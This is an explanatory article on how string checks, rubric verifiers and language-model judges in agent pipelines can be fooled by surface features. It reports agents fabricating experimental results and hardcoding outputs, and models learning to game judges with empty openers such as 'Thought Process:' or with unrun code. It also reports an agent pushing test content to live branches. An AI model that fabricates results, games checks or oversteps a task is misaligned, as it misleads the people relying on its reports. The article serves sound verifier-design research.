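# Why automated critics and verifiers can give false assurance when they check surface features

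## What critics and verifiers do in an agent pipeline

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running commands, and using the results to choose its next step. Developers often arrange agents in a pipeline, where the output of one step becomes the input of the next. At each handover, a person or program must decide whether the work is good enough to go on. In a pipeline that runs without people, a second program makes that decision. The agent that does the task is the worker, and the program or model that judges its output is the verifier, or critic. A gate is a point that work can pass only with the verifier's approval.

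Verifiers range from a single line of code that looks for a word to a language model as capable as the worker. Both give the same short verdict, so a "pass" from one looks much like a "pass" from the other. How much assurance a "pass" gives depends on what the verifier read and what it compared that with.

### From draft to approval

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial from the AI company Anthropic, follows one small pipeline from start to finish. The worker had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States. It received a list of seven topics, including demand charges (what a utility bills for peak power draw) and the finances of a named charging company. It could search and fetch web pages, and it had to give a short verbatim quotation for each source it cited.

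The verifier used a rubric, which is a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, and marked each one as met or not met. The rubric's requirements were much more detailed than the task's. It required a figure for demand charges, either in dollars per kilowatt or as a percentage of operating cost. It also required the charging company's net income or loss from its latest annual or quarterly report, with a citation directly to the filing on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website. For every citation, the verifier also had to open the page, find the quoted words, and decide whether they supported the claim.

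After 18 searches and page fetches, the worker saved a draft. A fresh copy of the same model, acting as the verifier, then read the draft without seeing how the worker had produced it, and found that it adequately covered five of the seven topics. The draft called demand charges a "wildcard" without giving a number, and it took the company's loss from a news article. The verifier failed the draft and sent its explanation to the worker to guide a revision. The second draft gave the number and cited a document from the SEC's website. The verifier rejected that document because it was an earnings press release that the company had filed there, so six of the seven topics passed. On the third pass, the worker cited the annual filing, the verifier marked every criterion as met, and the loop ended just under 13 minutes after it began.

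Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the same product, lists more results for this gate than pass and fail. "Satisfied" ends the work, and "needs_revision" starts another round. "Failed" means that the rubric does not fit the deliverable, for instance because the task and the rubric contradict each other. The number of rounds is limited to three by default, and the developer can set the limit as high as twenty. A worker that uses them all gets "max_iterations_reached", and no further evaluation runs. The unapproved file is still in the output folder, so a later step that collects it without reading the verdict will treat it as if it had been approved.

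Besides adding a review before acceptance, a developer can write "test your work" into the worker's instructions, send reminders after each edit, or make the worker look again when it tries to finish. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 such designs across seven coding models and found that a separate critic was more cost-effective than asking the worker to recheck itself. In one run, the worker wrote a regular expression, a formula for finding text, to pick dates out of a log file. It ran its own tests and declared the job done. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the IP address, and the expression missed the date. The worker repaired the expression and passed. In the run without a critic, the same model also tested its own work, but it failed.

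### What each kind of check reads

The simplest verifiers are presence checks, which pass if a given string, number, heading or file appears. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring tools that the company is retiring, describes an operation that returns 1 if the output contains the reference text and 0 otherwise. *Standard Scorers*, a page on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists a similar function and another that extracts an answer by regular expression and compares it with a target. If the target is "Paris", a containment check passes both "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is not Paris", because it only tests whether the word appears. A gate that opens once a file named results.csv exists is also a presence check.

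Format and range checks test the shape or size of a value. Anthropic gives "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" as an example of a good criterion, and a customer-service pipeline might allow a refund only if it is 100 dollars or less. Neither check tests whether the prices are right or the customer was owed a refund.

A number check can also compare the output with a known answer, but someone has to decide how close the two must be. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four widely used checkers of mathematical answers. One allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the right answer was 10,000 or more. Other checkers rejected correct answers because of a trailing full stop or a line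 break.

A model judge is a language model that grades the output, including answers that string comparison can't handle. Some judges get a reference answer. OpenAI's guide includes a sample prompt that tells the judge to give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for something similar in meaning and 0 for anything else. Other judges get a rubric, as in the charging-station pipeline. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a rubric-based judge for agents that operate websites. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before seeing what the agent did, and then scores screenshots of the run against each criterion. It also gives a separate verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The verdict can differ from the rubric score. For example, an agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full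 marks for execution but fails on outcome.

Some verifiers test the work by running it, so they don't rely on the worker's description. The standard example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, the verifier runs the software project's own tests on the worker's fix, which passes only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken. Actions in the world can be checked in a similar way. If a flight-booking agent reports "Your flight has been booked", a presence check would accept that sentence, whereas an outcome check would query the airline's database for the reservation.

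A formal proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and confirms mechanically that each step follows from the rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks checks on eight levels by whether passing entails that the claim is true and how hard it is to pass without having established the claim. Proof checkers rank first, executable tests second, and a model's own judgment last. The order is sensible for kinds of check, though a test suite that covers little can establish less than a careful expert would.

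Even Lean, on the top rung of the ladder, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement captures the problem somebody meant to solve. For example, a statement about all whole numbers that are both above 5 and below 3 is easy to prove because there are no such numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements like this one. Ding and colleagues conclude that the ladder ranks individual checks rather than whole systems. A theorem-proving pipeline can rank at the top for how it checks the proof and near the bottom for how it checks the translation into a formal statement, and a reader who sees only "verified" cannot tell which check the word refers to.

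### Two ways to be wrong

Any verifier that answers yes or no can err in two directions.

| | The work is correct | The work is wrong or was never done |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier approves** | Correct pass | False pass (false positive) |
| **Verifier refuses** | False rejection (false negative) | Correct rejection |

The false-pass rate is the share of bad work that a verifier approves, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good work that it rejects. The two can differ widely within one verifier. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based answer checker passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones, while a language-model verifier passed 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. Tests that run the work can also make either error. A suite with too few cases passes broken code, and Anthropic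 gives the example of a sound script that fails because the tests look for it in a particular place that the task didn't specify.

A judge's design can greatly affect its false-pass rate. Measured against human labels, Rosset and colleagues' website judge had a false-pass rate between 1 and 8 percent, while two earlier model judges had rates of at least 22 percent and at least 45 percent.

False assurance is a related problem in which a person or program relying on a verdict has more confidence in the result than the check supports. A false pass usually produces it, but a correct pass can too. If a verifier checks only that a report has a heading called "Results", it may approve a report that happens to be accurate. Anyone who takes that approval as evidence of accuracy is right only by luck, because an inaccurate report with the same heading would also pass.

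In a pipeline that nobody watches, a false pass usually does more harm than a false rejection, because a rejection is easier to notice. The worker gets the work back with a complaint and tries again, and if the complaint makes no sense, the rounds run out and the log records it. A false pass ends the loop and removes the reason to look again. Nowicki and Bhat write that too much strictness in their verifier adds an extra round, while too much leniency leaves the bad version in place. They also warn that approving everything is the default failure. If the step after the charging-station brief had been a financial forecast, a wrong loss figure would have entered the forecast as an established fact and spread to whatever used the forecast, with each later document looking better supported than the one before. By the time someone notices a problem, its source may be several steps earlier in the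 pipeline.

That is usually true but not always, because refusals have drawbacks too. When Zhang and colleagues used gates that rejected the worker's attempt to finish and told it to keep going, runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, cost 1.60 to 1.76 times as much as runs without gates. More work can also do damage. One model, asked to recheck a website deployment, committed test content to the live branches, left it there and failed a task that it had passed in a run without the request. A strict gate may also be the worse choice where delay is harmful, or where a cap on rounds means that good work never gets delivered.

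### When the verdict is also the reward

Developers use verifiers to train models as well as to check their output. In reinforcement learning, a score determines which of a model's behaviors are strengthened. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the result by the spread of the scores. If one answer in four passes, the average is 0.25, so before the division the passing answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. The program then adjusts the model to make answers like the passing one more likely and answers like the others less likely. This calculation treats a wrong answer that passes the same as a correct one. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, so an error that would have let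 through one bad output during checking instead trains the model to repeat the mistake in later tasks.

A verifier's errors do more harm when the model can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow training down. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that approved correct answers and any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off below what a sound verifier produced. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python code, which was never run, followed by an invented result. One such output gave roughly −33 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Gupta and Joshi put final accuracy at 0.6 percent with that flaw in the verifier and 85.6 percent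 without it. This was a toy task and the researchers planted the flaw, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in real training. It does show that a flaw rarely triggered at first can still ruin the model, because training makes the outputs that trigger it more common.

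## What the presence of a string or number shows

The trigger words in that experiment, "Certainly" and "python", had nothing to do with arithmetic. Developers normally check for something that good work tends to contain, such as a confidence interval when the task asks for one, so the check looks reasonable. But people usually take a match as evidence of much more than the string's presence.

### Six reports on one experiment

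A worker has to compare a new method with an existing one, called the baseline. Training a model involves random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed, so comparing a single run of each method could mislead. The worker must therefore use five seeds and report a 95% confidence interval (CI) for the difference in test accuracy. This range is calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true difference.

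Suppose the method beats the baseline by 1.0, 4.0, 1.8, 4.5 and 2.7 percentage points on five seeds. The mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.46. The usual 95% confidence interval for five values is 2.8 ± 2.776 × 1.46/√5, or 1.0 to 4.6.

The critic passes any report that contains "baseline", "five seeds", "95% CI" and two percentages. The "95%" in "95% CI" must not count as one of the two, which is easy to overlook when writing the rule. Here are six reports the critic might receive.

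| Report | Wording | What the worker did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Over five seeds, our method reached 84.1% on the test set and the baseline 81.3%, a difference of 2.8 points (95% CI 1.0 to 4.6)." | Ran everything and copied the figures correctly | Pass |
| Invented | The same sentence, word for word | Ran nothing | Pass |
| No interval | "Over five seeds, our method reached 84.1% on the test set and the baseline 81.3%. We did not compute a 95% CI." | Ran the comparison but skipped the interval | Pass |
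| Swapped | "Over five seeds, our method reached 81.3% on the test set and the baseline 84.1% (95% CI for the difference 1.0 to 4.6)." | Ran everything, then attached each accuracy to the wrong method | Pass |
| Wrong split | "Over five seeds, our method reached 88.6% on the test set and the baseline 82.0% (95% CI for the difference 5.1 to 8.1)." | Took the figures from the validation data, which it had used for tuning | Pass |
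| Reworded | "We trained both models with seeds 0 to 4. Mean test accuracy was 84.1 percent, against 81.3 percent for the standard method. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is 1.0 to 4.6 points." | Ran everything and reported it correctly | Fail |

The critic accepts all four bad reports and rejects one of the two good ones. We can't estimate an error rate from these cases because they are hand-picked, but agents do produce reports like them.

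Several studies have documented agents inventing results. In *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, agents repeatedly wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slowness, and then filled the output files with hardcoded values or fitted curves. The files met the format requirements. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a report claimed that a robustness check had catalogued 30 items in one historical text and 14 in another. No code had produced the catalogue, but a model judge still gave the report full marks. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared agents' papers with the files behind them and found mismatched results at rates of 5 percent for Codex, 31 percent for Claude Code and 77 percent for Kimi Code, which sometimes reported baselines it had never run.

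### Four claims behind one match

When a critic passes a text because it contains a particular string, the match shows only that the string is there. Someone relying on the pass may also assume that the statement containing the string is true, that recorded evidence supports the statement, or that the study behind it is sound. Each of these claims needs a further step that can fail.

A string can occur in a false statement, as in the swapped report, or in a true statement that the worker did not meet the requirement, such as "We did not compute a 95% CI." Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend that any substring check handle words such as "not". They also examined a cybersecurity benchmark that includes an attack that involves making a database pause and inferring its contents from the delay. The verifier searched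 the database log for the command SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused, and this overstated agents' performance by 32.5 percent.

A statement can also be true without any support in the project's files. For example, a worker that ran nothing might correctly remember 81.3% from a published table. If a buggy scoring script logs an incorrect 84.1% and the worker copies it into the report, the statement is false even though the log supports it.

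Finding a reported number in the worker's files doesn't show that it belongs to the result being reported. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that agents had written for a benchmark of open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for the value accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. It would also accept the 88.6% in the wrong-split report, because that number is in the logs. The proportion may differ outside this one benchmark, but a search would miss the same kind of error on any project that stores many results.

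Even perfect support for a number does not show that the study was sound. The honest report might come from a project where the worker tuned its own method for a week and left the baseline on default settings, or where test examples had leaked into the training data. Five seeds would not expose either problem, because every seed would share it, and the interval would be a tight range around a misleading number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that tests whether the words around a number identify the right result. They caution that its approval shows only that the files support the number, not that the experiment was any good.

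### When a match counts as evidence

A match can still be evidence of careful work, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often careless workers write the same string. If only careful workers wrote "95% CI", the string would be a good sign of careful work.

The critic's verdict depends only on whether the strings it checks for occur, so two reports with the same strings get the same verdict, even if the work was done for only one of them. Writing a string such as "95% CI" takes almost no effort, whether or not the worker did the work. A pass can therefore separate finished work from unfinished work only to the extent that workers who skip the work also tend to leave out the string. That tendency can change while the critic's code stays the same.

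The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

P(string | done) / P(string | not done)

The ratio is the chance that the string appears when the worker did the work, divided by the chance that it appears when the worker did not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a pass that the worker did the work equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The figures below are made up for illustration and assume that half of all workers did the work.

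| What the worker knows | String appears when work is done | String appears when it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance the work was done, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the check | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| The task asks for an interval | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| The exact string | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 51% |

If only one worker in five did the work, the same three passes would give 69, 28 and 20 percent, the last of which is unchanged from the starting figure.

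A worker can learn the criterion from the rubric in its instructions or from the check's feedback. The charging-station verifier sent its objections back to guide the next draft, which is sensible when the objections concern substance. But when a presence check sends back "missing: 95% CI", the worker learns which string to add. The same check can therefore be informative about a first submission and close to useless on the second.

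The ratio can even drop below 1. Suppose a worker's fifth run crashes and the worker honestly writes "four seeds". It fails the check, while a worker that ran nothing but writes "five seeds" passes. If there are enough cases like that, a pass is evidence against the work.

Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for jobs with cover letters. In April 2023, the site gave some workers a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job post. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million applications, measuring tailoring by how much a letter's keywords overlapped with the post's. Before the button was introduced, tailored letters got more callbacks. Afterwards, that correlation fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell the two apart. Employers turned to workers' track records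 on the site, which are harder to fake, and the correlation between those records and callbacks rose by 22 percent.

Callbacks show how employers reacted, so the correlation is indirect evidence of how well tailoring still identified good applicants. A more direct finding is that the tool most helped workers whose letters had been the least tailored, which narrowed the gap employers had relied on. Scientific writing shows a similar change. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex prose once went with better peer-review outcomes, but that the relationship reverses in manuscripts written with a model's help. *LLM verification* (2025) explains why in economic terms: when models make accidental attributes easy to produce, such as correct spelling or a discipline's idioms, those attributes separate good work from bad less well. A string is also an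 accidental attribute unless doing the work is what produces it.

### Why adding text never hurts

Many presence checks give a score instead of a single yes or no, often the share of required strings that appear. Such a score has an awkward property, and the proof is short. Let the score of a text x be

S(x) = w₁·m₁(x) + w₂·m₂(x) + … + wₙ·mₙ(x)

where mᵢ(x) is 1 if string i occurs in x and 0 if it doesn't, and no weight wᵢ is negative. Now add any text before or after x and call the result y. Every string that occurred in x still occurs in y, so no mᵢ falls, and S(y) ≥ S(x). Text inserted between sentences is just as harmless. The score can drop only if the new text splits a string that had matched, say by landing between "95%" and "CI".

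A worker can therefore append the swapped report to the honest one without losing points, even though the two contradict each other. A worker that is unsure of an answer can list every candidate. Training on such a score favors longer outputs for the same reason.

Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that grades some answers by checking whether they contain a given string. An agent that dumped the entire database into its answer scored 40 percent on the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent built on GPT-4o. Most of the first agent's score came from the 38 percent of airline tasks in which the customer asks for something impossible and success means leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these, so dumping the database added only about two percentage points.

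One remedy is a second score that falls when forbidden strings appear. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test whether a model that holds a user's private document shares what a task needs and withholds the rest. "Utility" is the fraction of needed items that appear in the conversation, so saying more can never lower it. "Privacy" is 1 minus the fraction of protected items that appear, and the overall score is the average of the two. With the same model asking the questions, Apertus-70B would rank above Llama-3.3-70B on utility alone, 82.4 to 74.7. But it disclosed far more protected items, scoring 57.8 on privacy to Llama's 98.3, which put it behind overall, 70.1 to 86.5. The privacy score penalizes only listed items, however, so adding irrelevant filler lowers neither score.

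### What a missing string can prove

A failed presence check can be much stronger evidence than a passed one. If every correct output must contain a certain string, its absence proves that the work is incomplete or wrong, regardless of any later evidence about the worker's honesty.

The absence of a string shows a failure only if the task requires that exact string. The next program in a pipeline may open a file by its exact name, in which case a different name is a failure. But the five-seeds task doesn't require the words "five seeds", as the reworded report shows. When a check is stricter than the requirement, failing it is weak evidence of an error. Of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' strict checker did not certify, human annotators could trace 57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in another. Treating "not verified" as "false" would have discarded more good numbers than bad.

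Presence checks also take little compute and give the same answer every time, which a model judge may not. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave one benchmark's model judge identical input twice, with its randomness setting at zero, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. Anyone can also read a presence check's rule and see what it leaves out.

In two small simulations, a rule-based citation checker rejected no genuine citations but accepted most of the fabricated ones. It gave each citation 100 points and deducted some for an old source, a suspect web domain or telltale content. It rejected any citation that fell below a threshold, and it logged the reason for every decision. In the first simulation, it accepted all 100 genuine citations, which the developer had checked by hand. The second simulation made 100 random draws from a pool of 50 genuine and 50 fabricated or conspiratorial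 citations, and about 52 of the draws were fabricated. The checker rejected 19 of the fabricated citations and accepted the other 33.

The checker never rejected a genuine citation, but its recall (the share of fabrications it caught) was only 0.37. An acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 1 / 0.63, or 1.6, and about 59 percent of the roughly 81 citations it accepted were genuine. Fabricated health claims often got through because they contained none of the conspicuous words its rules targeted. The developer had also written the fabrications by hand, with a different distribution of dates from the genuine sources, so these figures are weak evidence of how the checker would perform on real citations.

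The developer still argues for such checks, and the argument is good for narrow questions. Software can determine exactly whether a document identifier resolves or a quoted passage appears in the cited document. Asking a language model instead adds uncertainty for no benefit, and when a fixed rule goes wrong, someone can use the log to find which rule failed to fire and repair it. The developer proposes using software for questions with exact answers, keeping model judgment for questions such as whether a passage supports a claim, and allowing three results (verified, rejected and unresolved) instead of two. The unresolved category matters most here because the 33 fabrications did their damage when "no rule fired" counted as acceptance.

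### Exact match or containment

Whoever writes a string check must also decide how much of the output has to match. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes the two usual options. "Exact match" requires the output to equal the reference answer, so it rejects harmless variation. "Must include" only requires the output to contain the reference answer, so it accepts the answer whatever text surrounds it.

Both errors occur in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate copies of real websites. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on one such agent, counts 176 "must include" tasks and 45 "exact match" tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the loose matching, together with a flaw in the benchmark's model judge, overstates performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) checked whether the automatic evaluator had wrongly rejected runs in a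 165-task version. Among the runs marked as failures, they found 9 to 14 tasks that had succeeded, depending on the setup, or 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Many had the right answer in the wrong format. Because they reviewed only failures, they could not have found false passes, so the two studies don't settle whether the benchmark overstates or understates performance on balance.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a starker case in which wording decided the grade. A supervisor told two agents to change a recorded result from 0.710 to 0.85 because it didn't fit the hypothesis. Both agents refused, called the change misconduct, and left the file alone, but only the one whose refusal matched the grader's expected phrasing passed.

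Choosing a comparison gets harder when a model writes the verifier, because the model usually has no correct answer to test it against. Veritas, a system for writing verifiers this way, includes an instruction to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct work from wrong. Unless the task demands an exact match, the verifier should prefer to check for containment, set membership, equivalent meaning or data type.

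In one biology task, the worker received 11 protein sequences with certain positions marked and had to find the corresponding positions in six more. A verifier written without the instruction worked out its own answer from the examples and required an exact match. Its answer was wrong, so it rejected the only correct solution of the seven it judged. The Veritas verifier checked only that the file was well formed and that every listed position held a cysteine, the amino acid at all the marked positions. It judged all seven correctly, but this somewhat overstates its reliability because the six wrong submissions had missing or damaged answer files. It would have accepted a well-formed file that listed the wrong cysteines.

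Checks can also be too loose. In one banking task, the agent had to verify the customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. A verifier written without the Veritas instructions accepted either that record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer's date of birth or address appeared. When the researchers deleted the verification step from a good run, the run still passed because the date of birth remained in the conversation. The Veritas verifier required the database record, so it rejected the run.

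The model-written verifiers in the study mostly erred by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, even those from Veritas accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. Verifiers that came with the benchmarks more often erred by being too lenient. The team audited 82 of these from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Of the 158 suspected flaws that survived review, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One verifier graded a survival analysis by searching the worker's script for five text patterns. A single line of code that never ran could match all five, and the verifier passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers.

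Developers can use labeled examples of good and bad outputs to tune how strict the checks are. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models draft small sets of Python checks and then revise them against outputs already marked right or wrong. Many of the drafted checks tested only whether content was present. Revision left fewer of these and added more tests of consistency and meaning, although format checks remained the most common kind.

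In their example from AIME, a mathematics competition, the first draft accepted any response from which it could extract a final answer, as long as that number matched another one near the end. It had a function that compared the answer with the reference, but the acceptance rule did not use it. The revised version required the comparison and also rejected responses that gave several different final answers, so a worker could not pass by listing candidates. The F1 score, which penalizes both false passes and false rejections, rose from 38.8 to 80.1 out of 100. Much of that gain presumably came from using the reference answer, which a worker's new experiment does not have.

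## Why language-model judges also reward surface resemblance

A model judge can avoid some of the string critic's mistakes. Given the six reports on the five-seeds experiment, it would probably recognize "seeds 0 to 4" as five seeds, and it would understand that "We did not compute a 95% CI" means the interval is missing. But its verdict doesn't show whether it compared the work with the requirement or responded to features that usually accompany good work. If it responded to those features, it made the same error as the string critic, but nobody can read its rule to see what the rule leaves out.

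### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions, using a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge that supplied the reward. The judge received the question, the small model's answer and a reference answer, and had to reply YES if the two answers matched and NO otherwise. During training, the small model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94.26 percent of cases. Most of its other outputs were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of all these outputs as correct.

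To find out how common the flaw was, the researchers wrote ten empty answers: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one to a range of judges on questions from five test sets. None contains an answer, so every YES is a false pass. The prompt for general-purpose judges told them to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the false-pass rates in percent, averaged over the ten answers, for judges available in 2025. The last column gives the highest rate that any empty answer reached on any single test set.

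| Judge | Mixed subjects | Open-ended reasoning | GSM8K (grade-school math) | MATH (high-school math) | AIME (competition math) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
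| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| General-Verifier, a specialist judge | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| Master-RM-7B, the retrained judge | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

A developer who had tested Claude 4 Sonnet on only the first three test sets would have thought it fairly safe. OpenAI's o1 did worst on grade-school arithmetic and was almost perfect on competition problems. These are old models, and some newer judges accept almost no fixed strings. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tried 14 of them on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which accepted essentially one.

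The 2025 result still matters because ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal it. On VerifyBench, a set of human-labeled answer comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3 percent of the time and Llama-3-70B 92.5 percent. Both models compared real answers well, but a test set of only serious attempts can't show what a judge does when there is nothing to compare.

A judge given the correct answer may still accept a submission that contains only a colon. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. On the open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent,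 so the explanation accounts for at most part of the effect. It is consistent with their finding that, within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B judges had lower false-pass rates than the 32B and 72B ones.

Asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably help. When the researchers had each judge think step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but its rate on GSM8K rose to 95.5 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's overall rate rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

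Retraining worked much better. The researchers started from 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge. They added 20,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini, each cut off after its first sentence and labeled NO. In a typical first sentence, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the solver needed to find the mode, median and average, but gave none of them. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten empty answers 0.1 percent of the time, although none of the ten had appeared in its training data. It agreed with human graders about as well as before. Much of the improvement came from the older data, since the other team's judge, built on the same 7B model without the 20,000 extra examples, already accepted the empty answers only 1.1 percent of the time on average. The older judge's errors were concentrated in a few cases, such as "Thought process:" on the open-ended questions, which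 it accepted 10.9 percent of the time.

A language-model judge can learn to reject an answer with no content, but it is harder to teach it to reject a detailed, on-topic answer that doesn't meet the requirement.

### Grading against a rubric

Much agent work has no reference answer, so the judge gets a rubric instead. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model trains against such a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own weighted criteria. For each criterion k, the judge's verdict gₖ is 1 if it says the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

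R = [ Σ wₖ·gₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|·(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Positive weights mark what an answer should contain, and negative weights mark what it should avoid. If a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits the second criterion, the score rises to 1.

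Every weight in the training data was positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. This is the string score from the previous section divided by the total weight, with a model's verdict replacing each string match.

To estimate how often those verdicts were wrong, the researchers used the majority vote of three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a reference. They compared candidate judges with that vote on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions.

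| Candidate judge | Medical: false passes | Medical: false rejections | Science: false passes | Science: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These percentages are shares of all criteria judged, so the false-pass rate among unmet criteria must be higher in every row. Each candidate also wrongly passed criteria more often than it wrongly rejected them. Gupta and Joshi report the same tendency across their survey, with exceptions such as AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematical reward model that passed only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

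Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as their weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as their strong one. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers use judges like it. At every 25th training step they graded the model's answers to 300 test questions per field with both the training judge and the panel. A rising score from the training judge could mean better answers or more mistakes in the judge's favor, so they defined an exploitation rate that looks only at new gains:

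Exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

N is 1 if the judge credits a criterion at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. J is 1 if all three panel members find that the answer doesn't meet the criterion. If the model gains credit for criteria worth 100 points, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39 percent.

Under the weak judge, the share of newly credited content that the panel found missing from the model's answers rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. When 14B and 32B models were trained against the weak medical judge, the share rose about as much as it did for the 7B model.

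Results on HealthBench, an outside test that grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians, support this. The model trained under the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance in training could account for some of the difference.

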